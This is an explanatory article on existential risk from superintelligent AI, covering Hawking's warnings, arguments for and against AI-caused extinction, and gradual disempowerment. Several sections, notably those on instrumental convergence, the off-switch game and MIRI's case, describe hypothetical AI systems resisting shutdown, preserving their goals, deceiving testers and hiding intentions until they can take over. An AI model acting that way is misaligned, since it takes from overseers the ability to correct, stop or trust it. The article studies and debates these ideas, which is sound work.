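# Existential risk from superintelligent AI and the case for caution over speed

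## What did Hawking claim, and what do the terms mean?

On 19 October 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking spoke at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. He said the rise of powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and "we do not yet know which". The worst case is now called existential risk from AI, the possibility that machines far more capable than people could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Researchers, company leaders and governments disagree about how large this risk is and what to do about it. Some want companies to build the technology more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. Others think delay would cost lives or let less careful rivals take the lead.

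According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, Hawking believed there is "no deep difference" between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can. From this he inferred that computers can, in theory, match human intelligence and exceed it. He offered no further support in Cambridge, but he did in Hawking (2018), *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, the AI chapter of his last book. There he argued that computers can reach the human level because an earthworm's brain works in no significantly different way from a computer, and evolution leaves no qualitative gap between the earthworm's brain and ours. He argued that they can exceed that level because no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than a human brain does.

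All of this concerns what is possible, and leaves open whether or when anyone will build such a machine. In the chapter, Hawking estimates that computers will probably overtake people within a hundred years, assuming their speed and memory keep doubling every eighteen months.

Hawking said in Cambridge that everything our civilisation has achieved is a product of human intelligence, and that we therefore cannot predict what we might do once AI amplifies our minds. He hoped AI would end disease and poverty and repair some of the damage that industrialisation did to nature. He also warned of powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, great economic disruption and, in the future, an AI with a will of its own that conflicts with ours. With weapons and oppression, people do harm through a machine they control, whereas an AI whose aims conflict with ours might be beyond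 anyone's control.

Hawking's conclusion, "best or worst", is too strong if taken literally. A powerful technology could also turn out middling, or very good for some people and bad for others, and nothing in the speech rules this out. But a real chance of the worst outcome is enough to justify the worry.

### The claim from 2014 to 2018

Hawking had been making versions of this argument for two years. On 1 May 2014 he published a newspaper article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine. In *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence'*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be perhaps our worst mistake in history. The text in The Independent reads "facing potentially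 the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history". The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group mentioned in the article, quoted it with the words "ever to happen to humanity". Hawking used that wording in Cambridge but dropped "potentially", so he stated as a certainty that one extreme or the other would happen, which the 2014 article had presented only as a possibility.

The article also contains a distinction that the later speeches lack. The four wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

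Hawking's most quoted warning dates from December 2014. When the BBC asked him about an upgrade to his communication software that involved a basic form of AI, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) includes his opening remark that existing AI had proved very useful and the "I think" before his warning, both of which the shorter quotation omits. He said such an AI would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

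One of Hawking's later lines came from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who said in that BBC report that we cannot know whether a machine beyond our own intelligence will help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or conceivably destroy us. Carpenter thought a good outcome more likely. Hawking used nearly the same words in a video address for the GMIC technology conference, reported in Computerworld's *Stephen Hawking: Humanity could be 'infinitely helped' by AI*, and again at the Web Summit in Lisbon on 6 November 2017. The middle possibility, in which AI neither helps nor destroys us, doesn't fit easily with "best or worst", though Hawking used both in the same speech. He was blunter in Lisbon than in Cambridge. *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017) quotes him as saying that success might prove to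 be the greatest thing that civilisation has ever seen, "Or the worst. We just don't know."

Hawking's posthumous book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, and its AI chapter draws on several of these earlier texts. The chapter applies "best or worst" to "super-intelligent AI", where the speech had "powerful AI", and replaces the remark that we do not yet know which with an explanation of how things would go wrong. Hawking had first given that explanation in a Reddit question-and-answer session, which the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking: 'Technology seems to drive inequality'* (2015) summarised. He wrote that the real risk is competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants, because the ants are in the way. The chapter also mentions Carpenter's optimism without naming him, saying that "others"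 believe people can stay in command for a good while, and Hawking responds that he is "not so sure".

### What he asked for

In Cambridge, Hawking said that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014 because we do not know which way things will go, and that he was glad someone had listened. The University of Cambridge (2014) had also described the *Independent* article as a call for more research on the possible risks. In January 2015, Hawking signed an open letter calling for work on avoiding the pitfalls of AI while reaping its benefits. In the GMIC address, he said that existing tools such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for some results and not others, could not solve the control problem, so researchers had to find something that would.

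When Hawking suggested in Lisbon that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment", he wanted his listeners to stop and think about the benefit of AI to society as well as its capability, Ingham reports in *Stephen Hawking*. He was not proposing a halt to AI development in general, though he did want an immediate halt to the arms race in autonomous weapons. According to Quartz's *Stephen Hawking’s last book gives just two options for a positive future*, the positive use of AI was one of his two hopes for humanity, and the settlement of space was the other.

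Others took Hawking to be making a stronger claim. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in its summary of the 2014 article, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, describes the article as urging caution in developing AI. The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) noted in *Intelligent Machines* that Hawking's warnings, if taken seriously, could even imply that we should not strive for superior machines at all.

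Hawking's argument can support slower development, but only with further claims. Extra time would have to make the outcome safer, which depends on what people do with it. The added safety would have to outweigh the harm of delay, including deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure. There must also be some reason to think that rival companies and states can slow down together, or that one of them can usefully do it alone. Hawking defended none of these claims. He came nearest at the end of the 2018 chapter, where he observed that people invented fire, made repeated mistakes with it and then invented the fire extinguisher. With strong AI, he wanted us to plan ahead and succeed at the first attempt, since "it may be the only chance we will get". *The wisdom race is heating up*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Hawking advised, makes the same point in almost the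 same words. If this is right, the safety work has to be done before strong AI is built, but that doesn't settle how long the work will take or whether anyone has to slow down to make room for it.

### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. IEEE's *Hyper-intelligence* explains that the phrase "virtually all" in the usual definition distinguishes such a system from one that beats people at a limited set of tasks. A program that is superhuman only at Go, for example, is not a superintelligence.

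An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, which could happen without people dying out. Even a war or depression that kills millions is not an existential catastrophe if the world recovers, because the loss is not permanent. An *existential risk* is a risk of an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks* (2002), published twelve years before Hawking's article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom placed machine intelligence among the technologies that bring unprecedented opportunities and risks.

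*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Hawking's ant example illustrates this better than his phrase about a "will of its own," which can suggest a machine that wakes up and rebels. The hydroelectric engineer in the example has an ordinary goal and is good at reaching it, and the ants are harmed because that goal doesn't take them into account. A dictator who uses an obedient AI to crush opposition is a different problem, because the AI is doing what its user intends.

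*Deployment* is putting a trained model to use, either inside the company that made it or with customers. A model used only inside the company may already be writing code and running experiments for its developer, so it can do damage, or help to build its successor, well before any public release.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a cycle in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which are then better at doing the same work. Hawking had in mind an AI that improves itself without human help, and he thought we might then face machines that outstrip us by more than we outstrip snails. In practice the cycle can begin earlier, while people still direct most of the work.

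The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

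Good thought the explosion unquestionable, but many people have since questioned it, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks. The weak point is speed. Good's argument shows that a sufficiently capable machine could carry on the work of design, but not whether each round of redesign would be faster or slower than the last. If the first round takes two years and every later round takes half as long as the one before it, any number of rounds fits into four years, and "explosion" is a fair description. But improvements may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If every round takes longer than the last, progress slows down.

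The argument does not favour caution by itself either. James Barrat, writing in Gizmodo, notes that accounts of Good's paper often omit two parts of it. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and its sentence about the last invention ends with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good began as an advocate of speed but had changed his mind by 1998. In an autobiographical fragment that the New Statesman (2023) quotes, he wrote of himself in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would keep us from preventing a takeover by the machines.

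### AI in late 2026

As of early October 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI systems are improving quickly and already do part of the work of building their successors. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because METR's tasks do not measure reliably beyond that. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's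 AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (September 2026) claimed to have an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. Outside checks show weaker results. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A company can also hand over a large share of its research tasks without finishing its research much sooner, and nobody has yet published a finding that attributes a sustained doubling in the pace of research to AI.

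## How could a superintelligent AI cause human extinction?

The usual argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone is a chain of six claims:

1. People build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. These systems pursue goals.
3. The goals differ from what the developers intended.
4. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the systems act to get them.
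5. People cannot correct or stop the systems.
6. Humanity does not survive what the systems then do.

The first five links in the chain end in a loss of control, and the sixth leads from there to extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, sets out the whole chain in *The Problem*.

MIRI argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI system more computing power is easier than growing a larger brain. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. However, unlike most research, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

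*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes this link. El Louadi found no case up to November 2025 of sustained AI self-improvement without people, and he notes that people conceived every major advance in model design since 2023. His evidence that progress is slowing is weaker. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending grew, but by then the best models were already near the maximum score. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete kept rising into 2026. The first link also doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since people might reach superintelligence more slowly through ordinary research.

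When MIRI says an AI has a goal, it means only that the AI keeps changing the world in ways that produce a particular long-term result. Stockfish, a chess program, has no desires, but whatever its opponent does, it finds another route towards winning. MIRI expects a superintelligence to behave similarly because long projects in an unpredictable world require skill and persistence in getting round obstacles. Companies want AI that can carry out long projects, so they are training for both.

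The third link rests on how developers make these systems. They train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Good outputs don't show what the model would do in circumstances that training never covered. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Our ancestors acquired cravings that served that end, including a taste for sugar and fat, but the same cravings led people to eat badly once they could make junk food. Developers also face the separate problem of choosing a goal that would be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit.

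### Orthogonality

Being very intelligent would not necessarily stop an AI from killing everyone, according to the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A system could predict exactly what a moral philosopher would say against a plan and still carry it out. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also separates intelligence from goals, defining a machine as intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, whatever those are.

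Some philosophers reject the thesis because they believe that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully grasps one will want to act on it. On that view, a superintelligence that fully understood morality would want to act morally. Both beliefs are controversial. Bostrom replies that even if both are true, a system could be superb at planning but lack the kind of understanding that makes moral truths motivating, and it would be just as dangerous.

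Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They think the case for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. It assumes a machine with the general intelligence to surpass people at everything, which includes thinking about which goals are worth having. But it also assumes the machine would keep a foolish goal, which they think requires it to have only the narrower skill of finding means. However, a system needs some standard to judge a goal by, and if its only standard is the goal itself, it will endorse that goal. People revise their goals because they have many conflicting values. The objection is therefore stronger for an AI system with mixed values than for one with a single fixed aim.

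The orthogonality thesis implies that bad goals are possible, but not that they are likely, so the argument also requires its third step.

### Instrumental convergence

The fourth link is that agents with very different final goals have reason to use many of the same means, which is known as instrumental convergence. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by Steve Omohundro, begins with a robot that plays chess. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, because each would help it achieve its goal. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it.

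Bostrom's list of such means contains self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's goals unchanged is the least obvious. Suppose developers are about to replace a system's goal with a different one. The change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved, so a system that plans ahead has reason to prevent it.

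Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no survival instinct.

The argument therefore doesn't assume that the AI is malicious. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI's incentive to avoid shutdown comes from maximising reward, not from fear or resentment. MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site, much as Hawking compared it to an anthill. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that a system could do catastrophic harm without being conscious or hostile. They add that whether power is useful to a system depends on its objective and constraints, so a capable AI won't necessarily seek power.

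Russell thinks the trouble comes from giving machines fixed objectives, and that a machine uncertain about what people want would have a reason to let them stop it. He and three colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let U be the value to people of an action the machine might take, and suppose the machine doesn't know U. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for a person who knows U and permits the action only when U is positive, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than the other two. For example, if U is equally likely to be +10 or −20, acting at once is worth −5 on average, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth +5. The advantage of waiting disappears once the machine is certain of U, and it can reverse if the person makes mistakes. The result also doesn't explain how to train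 a system to have the right kind of uncertainty.

Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined agents with randomly selected desires and asked which choices rationality would favour. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or keep more options open later. He found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the thesis supports the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. His result is hard to apply directly to real AI systems, because their desires aren't random, but it undercuts the idea that rationality alone makes power-seeking almost inevitable.

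Seeking power is also risky for an AI system, because one that tries to escape human control and fails may end up with less influence than one that cooperates. This gives the system a reason to behave well while people can still stop it, but that reason weakens as its chances of success improve.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI (see AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025)). *Book Review* adds back two conditions that the title omits: that circumstances are anything like the present ones, and that developers use anything close to current techniques.

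The case is strongest at the fifth link, which explains why the usual way of making technology safe might not work. Engineers usually build something, watch it fail and fix it. MIRI points out that you learn little about whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A system with harmful goals and enough foresight to wait would behave just like a safe one in every test where it couldn't take over. The difference would first appear when it could take over, and by then a mistake might be irreversible. Developers would have to make the system safe on what MIRI calls the first critical try.

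MIRI argues that we can expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity without knowing how, just as a beginner playing Stockfish can predict the result but not the moves. It also argues that not knowing an AI's goals doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, any more than a lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning. MIRI thinks most of the goals a superintelligence might have are incompatible with human life. The lottery comparison is less convincing than the chess one, because training doesn't draw goals at random. Developers choose the data and the rewards, and much of the data is human writing. How much this improves the odds is one of the main disagreements between MIRI and its critics.

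MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the book's title does not claim complete certainty. They mean it as one might shout "You'll die!" to a friend about to drink poison, even though a miracle cure is technically possible. They still consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. *Book Review* agrees with their claim but would add "probably" before "dies".

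A six-link chain is nearly certain to hold only if each link is even more certain. If each link has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier links have held, the whole chain has a 53% chance. A 90% total requires the links to average about 98% each, while a 5% total requires an average of only 61%. Someone can therefore have large doubts about every link and still think the risk is serious, which is roughly what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded when he estimated probabilities for a similar chain. MIRI can reply that the links support each other and that catastrophe could arrive by several routes, which would raise the total. But then it has to defend those high conditional probabilities or the extra routes, which takes more than showing that each link is plausible.

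Direct measurement can't yet settle the matter. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used the book's argument to try out a method for checking whether decision-makers understand the grounds for deploying an AI system. They concluded that people can tie such an argument to measurements of the system itself when uncertainty is low, but may have to rely on theory when uncertainty is very high. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats the book's conclusion as depending on unresolved questions.

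### From loss of control to extinction

An AI system that escaped human control might leave most people alive, as a dictator who seizes a country usually does. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, left the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and overcame humanity's efforts to understand and respond to it.

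Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research institute RAND, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation didn't count unless every human died.

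The team concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors even if it involved every existing warhead, and that ordinary climate change would too. They couldn't rule out extinction through disease or through much more extreme warming, though either would be immensely hard to bring about. People are numerous and widely scattered, and some communities would isolate themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, when a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need:

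- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

The team thinks the attempt would fail unless the AI had all four. Vermeer does not rule out that someone could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

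RAND and MIRI disagree about the first item on the list. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. MIRI thinks extinction could be a by-product, for example if an AI built industry for its own purposes so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. This would reach scattered and isolated communities without the AI having to seek them out, so it avoids the main obstacle that the RAND team found. But it depends on machines that can make more machines on a planetary scale without human help, and no such industry exists. MIRI also concedes that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time.

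The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, criticised the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It sees no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to the three dangers the study examined. It also argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

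This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single attack that must succeed before anyone can respond. But most of the Dutch survived the occupation, so the example doesn't explain how conquest would lead to extinction. A ruler with unlimited time still needs a reason to kill people, or a project that kills them in the process.

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki separated these steps more carefully than either side does. In their main sequence, a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival or recovery fails. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could crash the world economy, for instance, does little to establish whether the survivors would die out.

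Sienicki and Sienicki express part of this as a conditional probability. If F is some hazardous process involving AI and Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction once F is under way, the chance of extinction given F is 1 − Q. The overall chance of extinction by that route is P(F) × (1 − Q). With invented numbers, a 20% chance of F and a 95% chance of survival would give a 1% chance of extinction. They estimate neither P(F) nor Q, so their framework cannot be used to judge whether the danger is large. It does make it harder to present evidence about P(F), which includes most evidence about AI systems misbehaving, as if it were evidence about extinction.

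### Do trained systems have stable goals?

An AI system can pursue a goal persistently without resisting shutdown. The chess program Stockfish plays relentlessly to win, but it does nothing to stop anyone from closing it, because its calculations cover only the chessboard. To resist shutdown, a system would have to account for its own operation and the people who could end it when it plans. An AI agent that runs long projects in the real world is more likely to plan this way than a chess program is.

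MIRI's argument also contains a tension. MIRI holds that training is too crude to give a system the goals developers want, yet expects the finished system to hold some goal firmly enough to defend it. Both could be true, since training on long tasks may reward persistence without determining which goal the system pursues. But training might instead produce habits that vary with the situation, including a habit of stopping when asked.

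El Louadi points to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter their users and agree with them, as a sign that they defer too much to people rather than coldly pursuing their own goals. But sycophancy is weak evidence that a model's goals are safe. Developers train models on human ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to flatter people, whether or not it would keep deferring once it no longer needed their approval. If trained systems turn out to lack stable goals, the case for expecting a determined takeover becomes much weaker, though accidents and human misuse would remain risks.

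### Would warnings come in time?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, expect plenty of warning before AI could cause human extinction. AI systems depend on people for energy, raw materials, chips and repairs, and a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and preserve the people it needed. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres were fully automated. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and each major step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene.

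Their point about dependence is the best reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone soon and survive afterward, and it matches the fourth item on the RAND list. It is a weaker reason to think that people would use the checkpoints. Companies would automate mines and factories because doing so is profitable, and they might see each step as progress instead of a warning. An AI could also hide its intentions until the automation was complete, and Ord argues that it would have reason to.

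MIRI expects the first systems that try to deceive their testers to do it badly, so observers will wrongly conclude that the behaviour is harmless. If one company stops out of fear, less cautious ones can carry on, and a shutdown would cost more as the economy becomes more dependent on AI.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Testers can look for progress in each of these abilities, although hidden behaviour is by nature the hardest to measure. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so there have already been some warning signs.

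The outcome then depends on how much time people have between a clear warning and a system they can't stop. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The Problem* guessed that three years of working with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent would make a takeover look three times less likely. This is only one person's judgement, but it shows how much an estimate can depend on the speed of the transition. MIRI's case is much stronger if that period lasts weeks rather than years.

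### Would a powerful AI leave people alive?

A superintelligent AI might keep humans alive to trade with them, but the gains from trade may not be enough to protect them. The economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker partner, because each can specialise in the work that requires giving up the least other output. MIRI replies that the theory fails when one side gains more by overpowering the other. People stopped "trading" with horses after inventing the car, and turned surplus horses into glue. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the weaker partner earns enough to pay for the food and land it needs.

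AI Impacts' *We don’t trade with ants* questions the comparison between people and insects. An ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around $5 a day, but we can't hire one because we can't communicate with ants. People and AI systems can communicate, so Hawking's anthill analogy may be a poor guide to how a superintelligence would treat us. But people would still need something to offer in trade, and a superintelligence with advanced robots could probably do any human job more cheaply itself.

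However, a superintelligent AI might lose very little by sparing humanity. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could use the rest of the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. But a system that gave human survival no weight would have no reason to accept even that loss, and the loss would be much larger early on, while the Earth was the only source of materials within reach. MIRI adds that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. That would be a reason to take away their computers, which it could do without killing them.

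A system that gave even a small weight to human survival might spare us, because keeping us alive would take few of its resources. Training on human writing and judgements could well produce some regard for people, but nobody can yet check whether a model has it or whether it would last as the model became more capable. A system that kept people alive for this reason also might not leave them in control of their future.

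## How could humanity survive and still lose its future for good?

People could live through the arrival of superintelligence and still permanently lose any say in what happens afterwards. The best-known classification of existential catastrophes comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It depends on the idea of *technological maturity*, which means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. Bostrom distinguishes four classes of catastrophe:

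- *Human extinction* before technological maturity. Someone might ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device to do so.
- *Permanent stagnation*, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A world government might use AI surveillance to block all further technological change.
- *Flawed realization*, in which humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and can't put this right. Machines without consciousness might replace people and build a rich civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy.
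- *Subsequent ruination*, in which humanity reaches maturity in good shape and later wrecks its prospects. A civilisation might live well under safe AI for centuries and then replace it with a faulty successor.

Bostrom gave the example of the calculating device in 2002, and the unconscious machines come from the 2013 article. The article also mentions a regime that blocks technology, but not the AI surveillance. The faulty successor is only an illustration. Bostrom thinks subsequent ruination is fairly unlikely because a mature civilisation could spread across many planets, would have few dangerous technologies left to discover and could ask superintelligent advisers to look out for trouble.

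Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which may include machines. An AI that killed every human and then built a flourishing civilisation would not clearly belong in the first class. If that civilisation were worth very little, the outcome would be a flawed realization. If it were worth a great deal, the outcome might not be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, though most people would surely call it one. Defining existential catastrophe to include any human extinction avoids this problem.

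Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more simply, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises both this definition and Bostrom's. Ord says such a catastrophe can happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia. He divides dystopias into those that nobody wants but nobody can escape, those that a small group forces on everyone else, and those that most people want because they are mistaken about what is good. AI could lead to each of these. Competition could push people out of the institutions that run their lives, a few people could use AI to seize power, or a society could make AI enforce the wrong values indefinitely.

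### What makes an outcome unrecoverable?

Bostrom classified even a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as "endurable" because humanity as a whole could recover, though he pointed out that it could still be terminal for the people it persecuted.

An outcome is unrecoverable only if the bad state persists and nobody left has the means to end it. The first condition is hard to meet. A tyranny with a 1% chance of ending in any given century would last 10,000 years on average, which is longer than recorded history, but it would have only about a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, roughly the time for which the Earth may remain habitable, its chance of ending would have to be about one in 14 million per century, far lower than any human institution has achieved.

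Bostrom argues that the longer the period one considers, the more likely humanity is to leave a static condition, either by reaching technological maturity or by collapsing and perhaps going extinct. A bad regime could therefore cause a permanent loss without being permanent itself, if it ended by killing everyone. But anyone who predicts a lasting dystopia has to explain what would keep rebellion, reform, foreign attack and bad luck from ending it, and with AI there are at least some possible explanations.

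### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to take over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through many small steps, each of which looks reasonable to whoever takes it. They also published the argument as a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference. They describe how the process could work but do not measure how far it has gone.

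They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people influence them in two ways. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook, since no society has ever been without it. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.

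A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI systems will tend to beat one that doesn't. At first people lose particular jobs. Later they lose management jobs too, because a human who insists on approving each decision slows the company down. As wages shrink, workers have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. Investors may still own the companies on paper while understanding less and less of what those companies do.

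Culture also depends on people. An ideology or habit that badly harms everyone who adopts it tends to die out with them. Once AI systems write much of what people read and also pass ideas to each other, ideas can spread without benefiting any human. People may also come to prefer AI companions and advisers to other people.

The loss becomes hard to undo when it reaches the state. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, so even a harsh government has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI systems as officials and soldiers has much less reason to do so. Countries that depend on oil revenue already have a mild version of this problem, since their rulers can often ignore the public.

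Losses in one area make the others worse. AI companies can use their wealth to influence laws, the laws can give them more wealth, and a culture that AI has shaped can make the arrangement seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. They think the process could eventually lead to absolute disempowerment.

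People could reverse this process while they still had something to bargain with, but after that it would be permanent. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and a revolt can succeed if soldiers refuse to fire. The paper proposes measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in important decisions, strengthening democratic institutions, and studying how to keep whole societies, not just single AI systems, serving human interests. But a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't, so these measures work poorly unless other countries adopt them too.

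If each AI system really did what its user wanted, it would warn people about the danger and help them avoid it. This would surely help, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to replace people. A manager who knows that replacing human staff is bad for society may still do it because the company would otherwise go bankrupt.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out people's reactions and include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In the past, new technology has also provoked resistance that changed its course. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance,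 partly because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. He can imagine politics dividing between "AI loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people it has pushed aside.

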